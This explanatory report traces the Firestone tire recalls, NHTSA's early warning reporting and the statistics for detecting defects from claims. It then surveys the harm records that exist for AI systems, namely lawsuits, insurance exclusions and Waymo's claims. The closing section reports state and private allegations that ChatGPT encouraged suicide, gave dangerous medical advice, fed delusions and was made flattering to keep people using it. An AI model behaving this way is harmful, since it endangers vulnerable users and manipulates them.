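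Lawyers for injured drivers had been suing since the early 1990s and knew about other cases. Public Citizen counted at least 59 lawsuits by the end of 1999. According to Ditlow, Ford and Firestone were settling cases with gag orders, which kept each family from sharing what it had learned with the next. In 1996, Arizona state agencies had confronted Firestone about tread separations, particularly in hot weather. Government agencies can notice a bad tire sooner than private owners because they run many similar vehicles and keep maintenance records.

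Tom Bliley, the committee's chairman, believed the recall would have come far sooner if each party had known what the others knew. He was probably right about NHTSA, State Farm and Arizona, but Firestone was receiving hundreds of claims a year, enough to investigate without the others' files.

### The recall of August 2000

In late July 2000 Firestone gave Ford access to its claims data. Within days, an analysis led mainly by Ford had linked 46 deaths to three models of 15-inch tire. On August 9 Firestone announced a recall of all the 15-inch ATX and ATX II tires it had made in North America, along with the Wilderness ATs made at Decatur. About 6.5 million of the 14.4 million tires covered were still in use.

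The number of deaths that NHTSA associated with the tires rose from 62 in mid-August to 88 by early September and later reached 271. As in 1978, replacements were scarce. Four weeks after the announcement, customers had received only about 1.75 million new tires, and Ditlow knew of at least five more deaths in rollovers. NHTSA also asked Firestone to recall another 1.4 million tires, many of them in other sizes. The company's claims files, which NHTSA analyzed in detail in 2001, became central to deciding how far to extend the recall.

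### The TREAD Act and early warning reporting

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law on November 1, 2000, less than three months after the recall. It required vehicle and equipment makers to tell NHTSA about foreign recalls of products like those they sold in the United States, which closed the gap that Nasser had described. It also extended the right to a free replacement to five years after a tire's purchase, up from three. The three-year limit had left owners of older 500s with a half-price offer.

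The Act also told NHTSA to create early warning reporting. Under rules the agency issued in 2002, makers must regularly send it information that might reveal a defect, whether or not they think one exists. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) sets out the duties of large makers:

| Information, sent every quarter | Makers of cars and other light vehicles | Tire makers |
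|---|---|---|
| Production | Numbers made | Numbers made |
| Claims and notices of death or injury | Details of each incident | Details of each incident |
| Property damage claims | Counts | Counts |
| Warranty claims | Counts | Counts of adjustments |
| Consumer complaints | Counts | No duty to report |
| Field reports, in which staff, dealers or fleets describe a failure | Counts, and copies of reports that don't come from dealers | No duty to report |

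Companies that make at least 5,000 light vehicles a year must file these reports, and tire makers must file them for any line of at least 15,000 tires. The threshold is lower for buses and emergency vehicles, and every maker of child seats has to report. Smaller companies need to report only claims and notices of deaths. The reports cover ten model years for vehicles and five years for tires. Under a separate rule, makers also send NHTSA copies of the bulletins they issue to dealers and owners every month.

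Insurers have no reporting duty under these rules. If State Farm found a similar trend today, its claims would reach NHTSA through early warning reports only if it had first sent them to the manufacturer. Placing the duty on the manufacturer makes sense if it has the fullest records, as Firestone did, but it leaves the agency dependent on the company with the most to lose from a recall.

NHTSA proposed a rule that would keep much of the information confidential, including consumer complaint counts, warranty claims, field reports and most production numbers other than those for light vehicles. Safety Research & Strategies' *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* accuses the agency of breaking a promise to publish parts of the data, and reports that the agency was sued over their release. NHTSA's spokesman said that releasing everything would have a "chilling effect". Companies may well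 be franker in private, but outsiders had done much of the work in both Firestone cases, and they cannot calculate a failure rate without the number of products made. Ditlow had asked Congress in 2000 to let independent watchdogs see whatever the companies sent to NHTSA.

The TREAD Act raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million. It also allowed up to 15 years in prison for deliberately misleading the government about a defect that had killed or seriously injured someone, but exempted people who corrected a false report in time. Prosecutors can also use other laws. After a criminal investigation involving the Transportation Department's inspector general, Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for concealing defect information from NHTSA.

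### Recalls that the data helped to start

Early warning data soon proved useful in the case of Steeltex, a line of Firestone light truck tires. NHTSA had investigated the line from September 2000 to April 2002 and closed the case because the tires failed about as often as competitors' tires. In June 2003, the agency denied a petition to reopen the investigation. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Tire Defect Petitions*, the first early warning reports from all the major tire makers arrived in December 2003. On February 26, 2004, Firestone announced a recall of about 487,000 Steeltex tires made for the Ford Excursion, about 297,000 of which were still in use. NHTSA said scrutiny of the new data had contributed to the recall.

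NHTSA also used the data when it rejected two wider petitions later that year, which alleged defects in all Steeltex tires made since 1995 and in those on ambulances. Property damage claims for the line were close to or below the average for light truck tires, and in every size at least two competitors had higher rates. The rate of claims involving injuries alone was above the industry average, though two major makers did worse, and the rate of fatal claims was among the lowest. The agency also hired an outside expert to examine 89 failed tires, and he found a wide variety of failures with no sign of a common cause. The data had helped to identify one dangerous group within a line of more than 40 million tires, which is more useful than a single judgment on the whole line.

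Bridgestone/Firestone later recalled 250,000 Bridgestone Dueler tires made in Japan between 1998 and 2002. Safety Research & Strategies describes this as the company's second recall that year to follow unfavorable early warning data. NHTSA's role is less clear this time, because the account says only that the data "allegedly" prompted the recall. The company estimated that 27,000 of the Duelers, about 11 percent, were still in service, compared with 61 percent of the recalled Steeltex tires, so the warning came too late to prevent more than relatively few crashes.

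### Missing reports and a missed defect

Early warning reporting works only if companies report fully, and for years NHTSA hardly checked whether they did. DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that the director of the agency's defects office told auditors it relied on the "honor system". NHTSA could inspect makers' records for compliance but had never done so. One unnamed vehicle maker admitted in October 2014 that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA staff had asked the company about inconsistencies but had not followed up. A large maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required data for about ten years, although NHTSA had discovered the problem in 2004.

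Honest reports could also be hard to use. Manufacturers had to sort failures into 24 broad categories, while an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could count as an air bag, seat or electrical problem. NHTSA staff said some companies avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. The heads of NHTSA's investigative divisions told the auditors the resulting counts were of little use.

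NHTSA reached a similar conclusion in 2023, finding that counts of complaints and field reports were the least effective part of the system and costly for companies to prepare. Individual claims of death, injury or property damage and copies of field reports were among the most effective. The agency listed 24 possible improvements, including monthly reports on individual incidents and a regular list of the safety problems that each maker was evaluating internally. It also wanted clearer rules on reporting software fixes sent to vehicles remotely, because some makers had only recently begun to report them. NHTSA said it expected to propose the changes through new regulations. Legislators drafting incident-reporting laws for AI face the same choice between aggregate counts and detailed case reports.

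Better reports alone would not have caught the General Motors ignition switch defect. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. NHTSA received data on the defect as early as 2003. In June 2007 General Motors gave the agency a state trooper's report on a fatal crash in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt, which listed the switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the connection between the switch and the air bags.

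That November the defects office considered investigating the air bags but decided against it and did not document why. The employee assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. General Motors began its recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. That August, The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (2015) reported at least 124 deaths.

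As with Boyden's email, NHTSA already had the important document in its files. The office had 13 people to collect and screen safety data before an investigation, and it received about 330 consumer complaints a day. Screeners set aside about 90 percent of them at first look, so more reports would not necessarily have helped.

### Slow investigations

Later audits found that some of these problems persisted. DOT OIG (2016) reported in February that the defects office had written a training plan in response to a 2011 audit but had not carried it out. DOT OIG (2018) recommended six changes to how NHTSA monitored recalls already under way.

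The latest full audit of the defects office appears to be DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). None of the 22 audit reports the inspector general issued between October 2025 and March 2026 was about NHTSA, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In the 2023 audit, 33 of 35 sampled investigations had missed the agency's own time targets. Preliminary evaluations opened in 2018 and 2019 took 617 days on average, against a target of 120. Those from 2021 averaged 296 days, but half of the investigations sampled from that year were still open, so the final average would be higher.

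The office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about as many investigations a year as before. Of 182 possible defects under review in September 2021, 74 lacked the score that staff were supposed to use to rank them. Some of these involved fires and fuel leaks.

NHTSA argued that it can get a recall without finishing an investigation. According to Global News, the agency said it holds manufacturers accountable while cases are still open and had already acted on half of the audit's recommendations. Figures from 2019 give its argument some support. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls that year but opened only 88 investigations, partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal talks. Such talks are quicker than a formal case, but they depend on both sides remembering what they agreed. In one case from the audit, NHTSA declined to open an investigation because it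 expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the company had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem.

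## How a defect is detected statistically from claims

A count of failure reports, such as State Farm's 21, can't show by itself that one product is worse than another. An analyst has to divide the count by exposure, the amount of use in which the failures could have occurred, and compare the result with the rate for similar products. Tires suit this method because the maker knows how many it produced, and when and where it made each one.

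### Rates and peers

The Center for Auto Safety's figures for the 500 show the basic calculation. Firestone made 4.1 million adjustments on 23.5 million 500s, a rate of 17.4 percent. It made 1.6 million on 30.3 million of its other radials, a rate of 5.3 percent. (The Center gives 17.5 and 5.5 percent, perhaps because it worked from unrounded counts.) The 500's rate was about 3.3 times that of the other radials.

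Chance can't explain this 12-point gap. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, random variation across so many tires would almost never separate them by more than 0.03 of a percentage point. The main uncertainty is whether the groups were comparable. An adjustment shows only that a dealer gave a customer some credit, whether for a vibration or a blowout. Buyers of one line may have complained more readily, or dealers may have treated them more generously. If Firestone made more of its 500s in the early 1970s, those tires also had more time to be returned. More data would not have removed these biases. They seem unlikely to have tripled the rate, but they make the exact ratio uncertain.

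NHTSA had a much better comparison in 2001. For the 1995 to 1997 model years, Ford fitted new Explorers with about 2.4 million Firestone tires and about as many Goodyears of the same size, and it recommended the same pressure for both. There were 486 tread separation claims for the Firestones and one for the Goodyears. Because both brands were fitted to the same vehicle, the Explorer could not explain the difference.

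NHTSA counted claims for property damage or injury instead of adjustments, since many adjustments were unrelated to tread separation. Firestone's claims database also usually recorded the tire's full identification number, which many consumer complaints lacked. Tire makers defined claims slightly differently, but NHTSA thought the differences favored Firestone, which had left out claims without a valid number while its competitors often included them.

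Comparing the same tires on different vehicles was harder. Firestone said the claims rate for its ATX and Wilderness tires was eight times as high on Explorers as on Ford's Ranger pickups. Ford replied that most Rangers with these tires had gone to northern states, where cooler weather made separations less likely. The comparison therefore mixed the effects of vehicle and climate.

### Testing a small count against chance

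With only a few failures, chance matters much more. The usual test starts with the expected number of events, E, which is the exposure multiplied by the ordinary failure rate. If failures are rare and independent of one another, their number follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing k or more is:

P(k or more) = 1 − the sum of e^(−E) × E^i / i!, for i from 0 to k − 1

Whether a number of claims suggests a defect depends on how many of the tires are in use. Suppose that ordinary tires produce four claims per million and that an insurer has received 21 for one model. If its customers drive on 2 million of those tires, it should expect 8 claims, and the chance of getting 21 or more is about 1 in 10,000. If they drive on 5 million, it should expect 20, and the chance is 44 percent. Anyone who wanted to test State Farm's 21 reports in 1998 would therefore have needed to estimate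 how many of the tires its customers were using.

The result is the probability of getting at least this many claims if the tire were ordinary. This differs from the probability that the tire is ordinary, which also depends on how common defects are.

The test also overstates the evidence if claims come in clusters, as they can after a heat wave or a television report. Clustering raises the variance of the count above its mean, while a Poisson distribution assumes the two are equal. With 8 expected claims, the Poisson standard deviation is 2.8, so 21 claims is 4.6 standard deviations above the expected count. If clustering doubled the standard deviation, 21 claims would be only 2.3 standard deviations above it, which is much weaker evidence but still justifies a closer look.

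### How early crash records could have flagged the Explorer

The evidence for a test like this was in public records well before the 2000 recall. Whitfield and Whitfield (2004), in *Improving surveillance for injuries associated with potential motor vehicle safety defects*, applied a Poisson criterion to NHTSA's database of fatal crashes, which records whether a tire problem was reported. They borrowed the method from screening for drug side effects and concluded that it could have helped avert the Firestone failure.

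A follow-up, *NHTSA's Secret Data and Ford Explorers in Fatal, Post-recall, Tire-related Crashes* (Whitfield, 2006), suggests that the defect could have been detected as early as 1996. Whitfield looked at midsize sport utility vehicles in which an occupant had died and compared Explorers with the rest. In 1996, investigators reported a tire failure in 7 of 220 Explorers but only 1 of 429 other vehicles. Whitfield used Fisher's exact test, which takes the eight tire failures as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between the two groups. The probability was 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The difference stayed significant in every later year up to 2004, when the data ended.

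A signal in the 1996 data would have come about two years before State Farm's email and four years before the recall. By the end of 1996, tire-related Explorer crashes had killed 15 people. The total had reached 109 when KHOU broadcast its story in February 2000.

But this date is optimistic, because Whitfield already knew which vehicle to examine. An analyst in 1997 would have had to test many vehicles and types of failure, and with a few hundred tests, chance alone would probably have produced a result as striking as 1 in 370. The 1997 figures, 12 of 255 Explorers against 4 of 540 others, would have made the case much stronger. The database also doesn't record a tire's make, model or size, so investigators could have used it to identify the Explorer but not Firestone.

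NHTSA objected to the 2004 article. In *Unwarranted Assumptions about FARS data*, Joseph Carra, who directed the agency's statistics center, accepted the article's statistics on tires and fires but disputed its assumptions about the crash database. Whitfield and Whitfield replied that they meant the method only to rank possible problems for engineers and statisticians to review. A small, imperfect count can be good enough for that purpose, because a false alarm takes some staff time instead of causing a recall.

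Publicity may also have skewed the data after 2000 by making police look harder for tire failures on Explorers. Whitfield doubted that this explained the continuing gap between Explorers and other vehicles, because the gap was widest on fast roads. In fatal rollovers from 2002 to 2004, investigators reported tire failures in 21.6 percent of Explorers on roads with a 70 mph limit, against 7 percent of other vehicles. On 55 mph roads, the Explorer's share was lower than the others'. Publicity alone would not obviously explain why the gap varied with the speed limit.

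### Allowing for a tire's age

A two-year-old tire that hasn't failed may be sound, or it may not have had time to fail. In 2001, Firestone defended its Wilderness AT tires by saying their claims record was "dramatically better" than that of the tires it had already recalled. NHTSA replied that the recalled tires were older, and it compared the claims records again with tires of the same age.

The agency first counted the claims made within 56 months of each plant's first ATX tire, then did the same for the Wilderness tires over a similar period. By this count, Wilderness tires from the Wilson, North Carolina, and Joliette, Quebec, plants did about as badly as the recalled ATX tires from those plants, and in some cases far worse. Next, it plotted claims against age for each plant.

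| Plant | Age at which claims began to climb | Level that claims for its ATX tires reached |
|---|---|---|
| Decatur | 1–2 years | About 1,000 per million tires |
| Wilson | 2–3 years | Nearly 200 per million |
| Joliette | 3–4 years | Nearly 100 per million |

The Decatur figure is higher than that plant's overall rate of about 550 per million, probably because the overall rate includes younger tires that had not had time to fail.

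Even these curves understate the danger of an old tire, because they divide claims by every tire made, including those that owners have already worn out and thrown away. NHTSA therefore also calculated the cumulative hazard, which divides each period's failures by the tires still in use at the time:

H(t) = d₁/n₁ + d₂/n₂ + … + dₜ/nₜ

Here d is the number of failures in a period and n is the number of tires still in service when it begins. Suppose a company made a million tires, 400,000 are still in use after five years, and 40 of those fail in the sixth year. The simple rate rises by 40 per million, but the hazard rises by 100 per million, which is the risk that year to someone still driving on the tires.

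The difference was large. Firestone's own model of tread wear estimated that fewer than 40 percent of the Wilderness tires under investigation would remain in service after five years, and for Wilson's ATX tires the two curves separated clearly at about that age. The hazard curve depends on the estimate of surviving tires, so its later years are less certain. But NHTSA found the same pattern with both methods, and the Wilderness tires were following the same trend as the ATX tires from the same plants.

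Based on that pattern, the agency predicted many more failures and looked for early signs of them in intact tires. It collected tires at random from hot states and had a laboratory examine them with shearography, which uses lasers to detect hidden separations. NHTSA sorted the results into seven stages of severity. Among Wilderness tires that had lost at least 30 percent of their tread, about 30 percent had reached one of the four worst stages. Only one tire from the comparison brands had done so. This evidence did not depend on who had filed a claim, which removes much of the concern about reporting bias.

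### Tracing claims to one factory and period

Claims data can also narrow down where and when a problem arose. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) analyzed 2,597 claims by plant, year of manufacture and age at failure. The claims involved Firestone tires made between 1991 and 1999 in the size at the center of the 2000 recall. Firestone's Decatur plant had a bitter labor dispute from 1994 to 1996, during which the company hired replacement workers, introduced 12-hour shifts and sought pay cuts. Within four years of manufacture, tires made there in those years were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tires from the other plants.

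Decatur might simply have been a worse factory, or the whole company might have made worse tires in those years. To separate these possibilities, Krueger and Mas fitted a Poisson model of this form:

log(expected claims) = a + b × log(tires made) + c × Decatur + d × dispute years + g × (Decatur × dispute years) + terms for age and tire type

"Decatur" and "dispute years" equal 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The coefficient c measures any lasting difference between Decatur and the other plants, d measures any change that affected all the plants, and g measures the extra change at Decatur during the dispute. Krueger and Mas estimated g at 1.48. Since the model uses logarithms, this means e^1.48, or about 4.4, times as many claims as the other factors would predict. They found that the claims varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, so they widened their margins of error, and the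 effect remained significant.

Krueger and Mas then tested rival explanations. In 1995 Ford had opened a new Explorer plant in St. Louis that sent many vehicles to the hot Southwest, so Decatur's tires might have failed more often because of where they were sent. But in a separate analysis of complaints to NHTSA, the effect was larger when they counted only replacement tires, which Ford did not distribute. Firestone's laboratory tests also weighed against this explanation. On a test wheel, with load, pressure and temperature fixed, Decatur's tires from the dispute ran about 17 miles less before failing than the other results would predict, even though all of them had met the official speed standard.

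Krueger and Mas blamed the labor conflict more broadly, not just the untrained replacements, because of when the bad tires were made. Complaints were fairly low for tires made in early 1995, when replacements were building many of them. Complaints peaked for tires made in early 1994, when Firestone was demanding concessions, and again for tires made from late 1995 to mid-1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side.

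This is good evidence that something went wrong at Decatur, but weaker evidence of what it was. There were thousands of claims but only one factory with a dispute like this, so any other change that began and ended at Decatur over the same years would look the same in the data. Krueger and Mas acknowledged this possibility and called their evidence "circumstantial". NHTSA knew of differences between the plants but could not identify why their tires began to fail at different ages. It also found tires from Wilson defective, which the dispute can't explain because Wilson was a nonunion plant and had no strike. Most likely, bad conditions at Decatur made a weak design worse.

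### When the exposure is unknown

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often don't know how many people have taken each drug. They therefore look for disproportionality: whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of this product's reports that concern the problem) ÷ (share of other products' reports that concern it)

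The same comparison can be made for the Explorer using fatal crashes instead of reports. In 1996, tire failures featured in 3.2 percent of the Explorer's fatal crashes and 0.2 percent of the comparison group's, a ratio of about 14. By 1998, the ratio had fallen to about 6, even though the Explorer's share had risen to 5.6 percent, so the fall did not mean the Explorer had become safer. The comparison group had only one fatal crash involving tire failure in 1996, and one more would have halved that year's ratio. An analyst should therefore look at the number of events as well as the ratio.

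Shares can also mislead because they have to add up to 100 percent. If a product is bad in every respect, no single problem stands out. If one problem gets heavy publicity, the shares of all the others fall, even though their true rates haven't changed. Disproportionality is useful for choosing what to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many people a product will hurt, so a true rate is better if investigators can obtain the exposure.

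Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues applied a related method to NHTSA's consumer complaints in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*. A popular car gets more complaints than a rare one even if it is no less reliable, so they compared shares of complaints instead of totals. Their system repeats the comparison for each combination of vehicle and component over a moving 180-day window and issues an alert when complaints rise above the historical norm.

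### Repeated tests and thousands of products

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests a product with no defect once a month and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent, assuming that each month's data are independent. If the testing continues, a false alarm eventually becomes more likely than not.

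A sequential test avoids this by setting a limit on false alarms over the whole period of monitoring. One version compares how well two hypotheses fit the data: that the failure rate is ordinary, and that it has doubled. After n failures, with E expected, the ratio in favor of doubling is:

L = 2^n × e^(−E)

If the rate is ordinary, the chance that L will ever reach 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however often the analyst checks. With 21 claims and 8 expected, L is about 700. That is strong evidence, but weaker than the 1 in 10,000 from the single test, because this method allows the analyst to check at any time. If 20 claims were expected instead of 8, L would be well below 1, and an ordinary rate would explain the data better.

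Screening many products multiplies false alarms. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 product lines, 20 of which have a serious defect. A test that catches 80 percent of defects and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound products would find 16 of the defective lines and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the test would miss more defects or find them later.

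Jones and colleagues' system issued 15,490 alerts from NHTSA complaints between 1996 and 2025. That is more than 500 a year, several times the number of investigations NHTSA opens. Half of the alerts were based on eight complaints or fewer. Many never led to a recall, but that doesn't prove they were false, because regulators miss defects too.

Jones and colleagues also tried the system on the General Motors ignition switch. It flagged 19 of the 24 recalled vehicles, on average more than seven years before the recall. This is encouraging, but a system that issues so many alerts will flag some vehicles by chance. A fairer test would also measure how often it flagged similar vehicles without the defective switch.

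A 2015 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA had never established what its statistical screening tests would show if there were no defects. Without that baseline, staff could not tell random variation from a real trend. The team responsible for early warning data had four people, including one statistician.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade association, has since told NHTSA that the agency has not justified its continued demand for total counts of complaints, warranty claims and field reports. But if NHTSA gets so little from these counts partly because it analyzes them poorly, it should fix its tests before it stops collecting the counts.

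### How many events it takes to detect a doubling

Before monitoring a product, an analyst can work out how much exposure the test will need. A good approximation is:

E = [(z₁ + z₂) ÷ (2 × (√R − 1))]²

E is the number of events expected at the ordinary rate, and R is the multiple of that rate to detect, so R is 2 for a doubling. z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm (1.64 for 5 percent, 3.09 for 1 in 1,000), and z₂ depends on the chance of detecting a real increase (0.84 for 80 percent). For a doubling, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection, E is (2.49 ÷ 0.83)², or 9.

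The table shows the expected events needed for an 80 percent chance of detection in a single test.

| True increase in the failure rate | 5 percent false-alarm risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 31 | 77 | 103 |
| Doubling | 9 | 23 | 30 |
| Tripling | 3 | 7 | 10 |

A regulator that screens thousands of products needs one of the stricter columns. Cutting the risk of a false alarm from 5 percent to 1 in 10,000 takes only a little over three times as much exposure. Detecting a 50 percent rise instead of a doubling also takes more than three times as much.

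The analyst then converts the expected number of claims into exposure, meaning the number of products or amount of use needed to produce them. If ordinary tires produce four claims per million, 23 expected claims require nearly 6 million tires. For a chatbot, exposure would be measured in conversations. If only one failure in ten leads to a claim, an analyst who starts from the true failure rate needs ten times as much exposure. The defect in the Firestones on Explorers was much easier to detect because they produced hundreds of claims, when only one or a few would be expected from the Goodyear record. Even if the expected number had been five, the first 21 claims would have been overwhelming evidence of a difference, and Firestone had them years before it announced the recall.

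## What injury and claims records exist for AI models

An analyst could divide the claims against Firestone by the number of tires it had made to get a claim rate. The records of harm from general-purpose AI models are scattered among courts, insurers, newsrooms and the providers themselves, and hardly any include how much people used the model. Driverless cars are the main exception. They show that claims data can reveal a lot about an AI system when the harm is a crash and the company discloses its mileage.

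### Lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits contain the most detailed accounts of individual harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

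Firestone also blamed its customers, and investigators could check that defense against the return rates of other tires. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable figures for chatbots. In a lawsuit, a saved conversation has one advantage over a torn tire as evidence. It preserves the exact words and when they were written, although tracing them to a particular model version is harder.

OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen of them with other lawyers and added four more on October 14. California's courts have combined many of these cases in a single proceeding, which may help the plaintiffs' lawyers see patterns that a family suing alone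 would miss.

Dozens of lawsuits are still a poor measure of how often chatbots hurt people. A case usually needs a grave injury, a surviving transcript, and a family and lawyer willing to spend years on it. Someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice and recovered is unlikely to sue. Many cases also end before a court decides what happened. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot, agreed to settle suits by several families, much as Firestone had settled with the Neals.

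Totals for all AI litigation are even less useful. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 137 percent between 2024 and 2025. But the two largest categories it listed were patent and copyright claims. The third, at 10.2 percent, was "personal injury", which covered matters such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data. A regulator that used the rise in lawsuits to measure injuries would mostly be counting other kinds of claims.

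### The state cases

Unlike private plaintiffs, state attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. In early 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Whether a chatbot is legally a product is still in dispute.

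On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main charge is that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the examples include:

- encouraging suicide and violence, assisting with them or failing to discourage them
- giving dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice
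- feeding paranoia and delusions
- collecting children's data without proper consent

The states also allege that OpenAI made its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them. Iowa added a claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

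The states behind the eight lawsuits over ChatGPT coordinated their cases, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so an analyst should treat the lawsuits as closer to one warning than to eight independent ones. The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, so they do not have to show that it fails more often than other chatbots.

The lawsuits may matter more for the records they bring out. In June a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for wide-ranging information, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Such requests resemble the special order that NHTSA sent to Firestone in 1978. They could produce internal counts of complaints and flagged conversations, but only for one company at one point in time, and courts often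 keep documents exchanged in a lawsuit confidential.

### What insurers know, and what exclusions hide

Insurers learn of harms when customers file claims, which is how State Farm noticed the ATX. Many businesses that use chatbots have general liability insurance, which pays when outsiders say the business injured them, damaged their property or caused some other harms, such as defamation. Older policies seldom mention AI, so they may cover harm caused by AI because nothing excludes it, which insurers call silent coverage.

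The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wording that much of the insurance industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced three optional clauses on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for that last category. The third applies to a company's products and completed work, and removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Insurers had asked for such clauses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

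The year before, the insurer Berkley had introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was made with AI.

Nobody has published a count of the policies that now contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO clauses. She expected insurers to adopt them quickly, though she thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses at ISO's parent company, Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. A commentator quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 policy renewals to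 give the first real indication of how widely the clauses are used.

Exclusions probably reduce the amount of claims data. A business that knows its policy excludes AI has less reason to report an AI-related loss to its insurer, so it may settle with the injured person itself and keep the records. If it does submit a claim, the insurer can reject it because generative AI was involved, without working out what went wrong. The insurer then also has no motive to recover money from the model's provider. The chance to recover money was one reason State Farm's staff paid attention to tires.

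Silent coverage isn't a much better source of data, though. If an insurer pays a defamation claim and files it under defamation, nobody can later search for the cases in which a chatbot wrote the false statement. Similarly, health insurers pay for the hospital stay after someone follows bad medical advice, but the bill rarely records where the advice came from.

Specialist AI insurance could eventually produce better records. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To price such a policy, an insurer has to ask which model the customer uses, what it is used for, and how often it fails. The law firm Fenwick compares this shift to cyber insurance, which also began as silent coverage before insurers introduced exclusions and then separate policies. But businesses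 buy these policies, so the records would still miss most people who use a chatbot at home. And no insurer has a routine duty to tell a safety regulator which models its claims involve.

### Waymo's claims record

The best evidence of what insurance claims can show about an AI system comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Liability claims are demands for compensation by other people, such as a cyclist or the owner of a dented car. Swiss Re calculated the human rate from its own large collection of claims, matched to the zip codes where Waymo drove.

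The first study covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix without a human at the wheel. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims and a significant fall in property damage claims. At the human rate of about 1.11 injury claims per million miles, Swiss Re would have expected about four. If Waymo were only as safe as a human driver, the chance of seeing none would be about 1.5 percent by the Poisson formula given earlier. This suggests that Waymo was safer, but a single serious crash could have changed the result.

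The second study, in 2024, was much stronger. It covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had about 26. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the reductions as 88 and 92 percent. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with a tougher benchmark, people driving newer cars with modern driver-assistance features. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent.

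Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, and the company supplied the mileage and its own claims data. Waymo had an interest in the result, but claims are harder to manipulate than most safety statistics because the injured person decides whether to make one. People may also be more willing to claim against a rich company than against a neighbor, which would make Waymo look less safe than it is.

Waymo's more recent safety figures are for crashes rather than claims. In September 2026, after 270 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 93 percent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The latest claims comparison covers less than a tenth of the miles its cars have driven.

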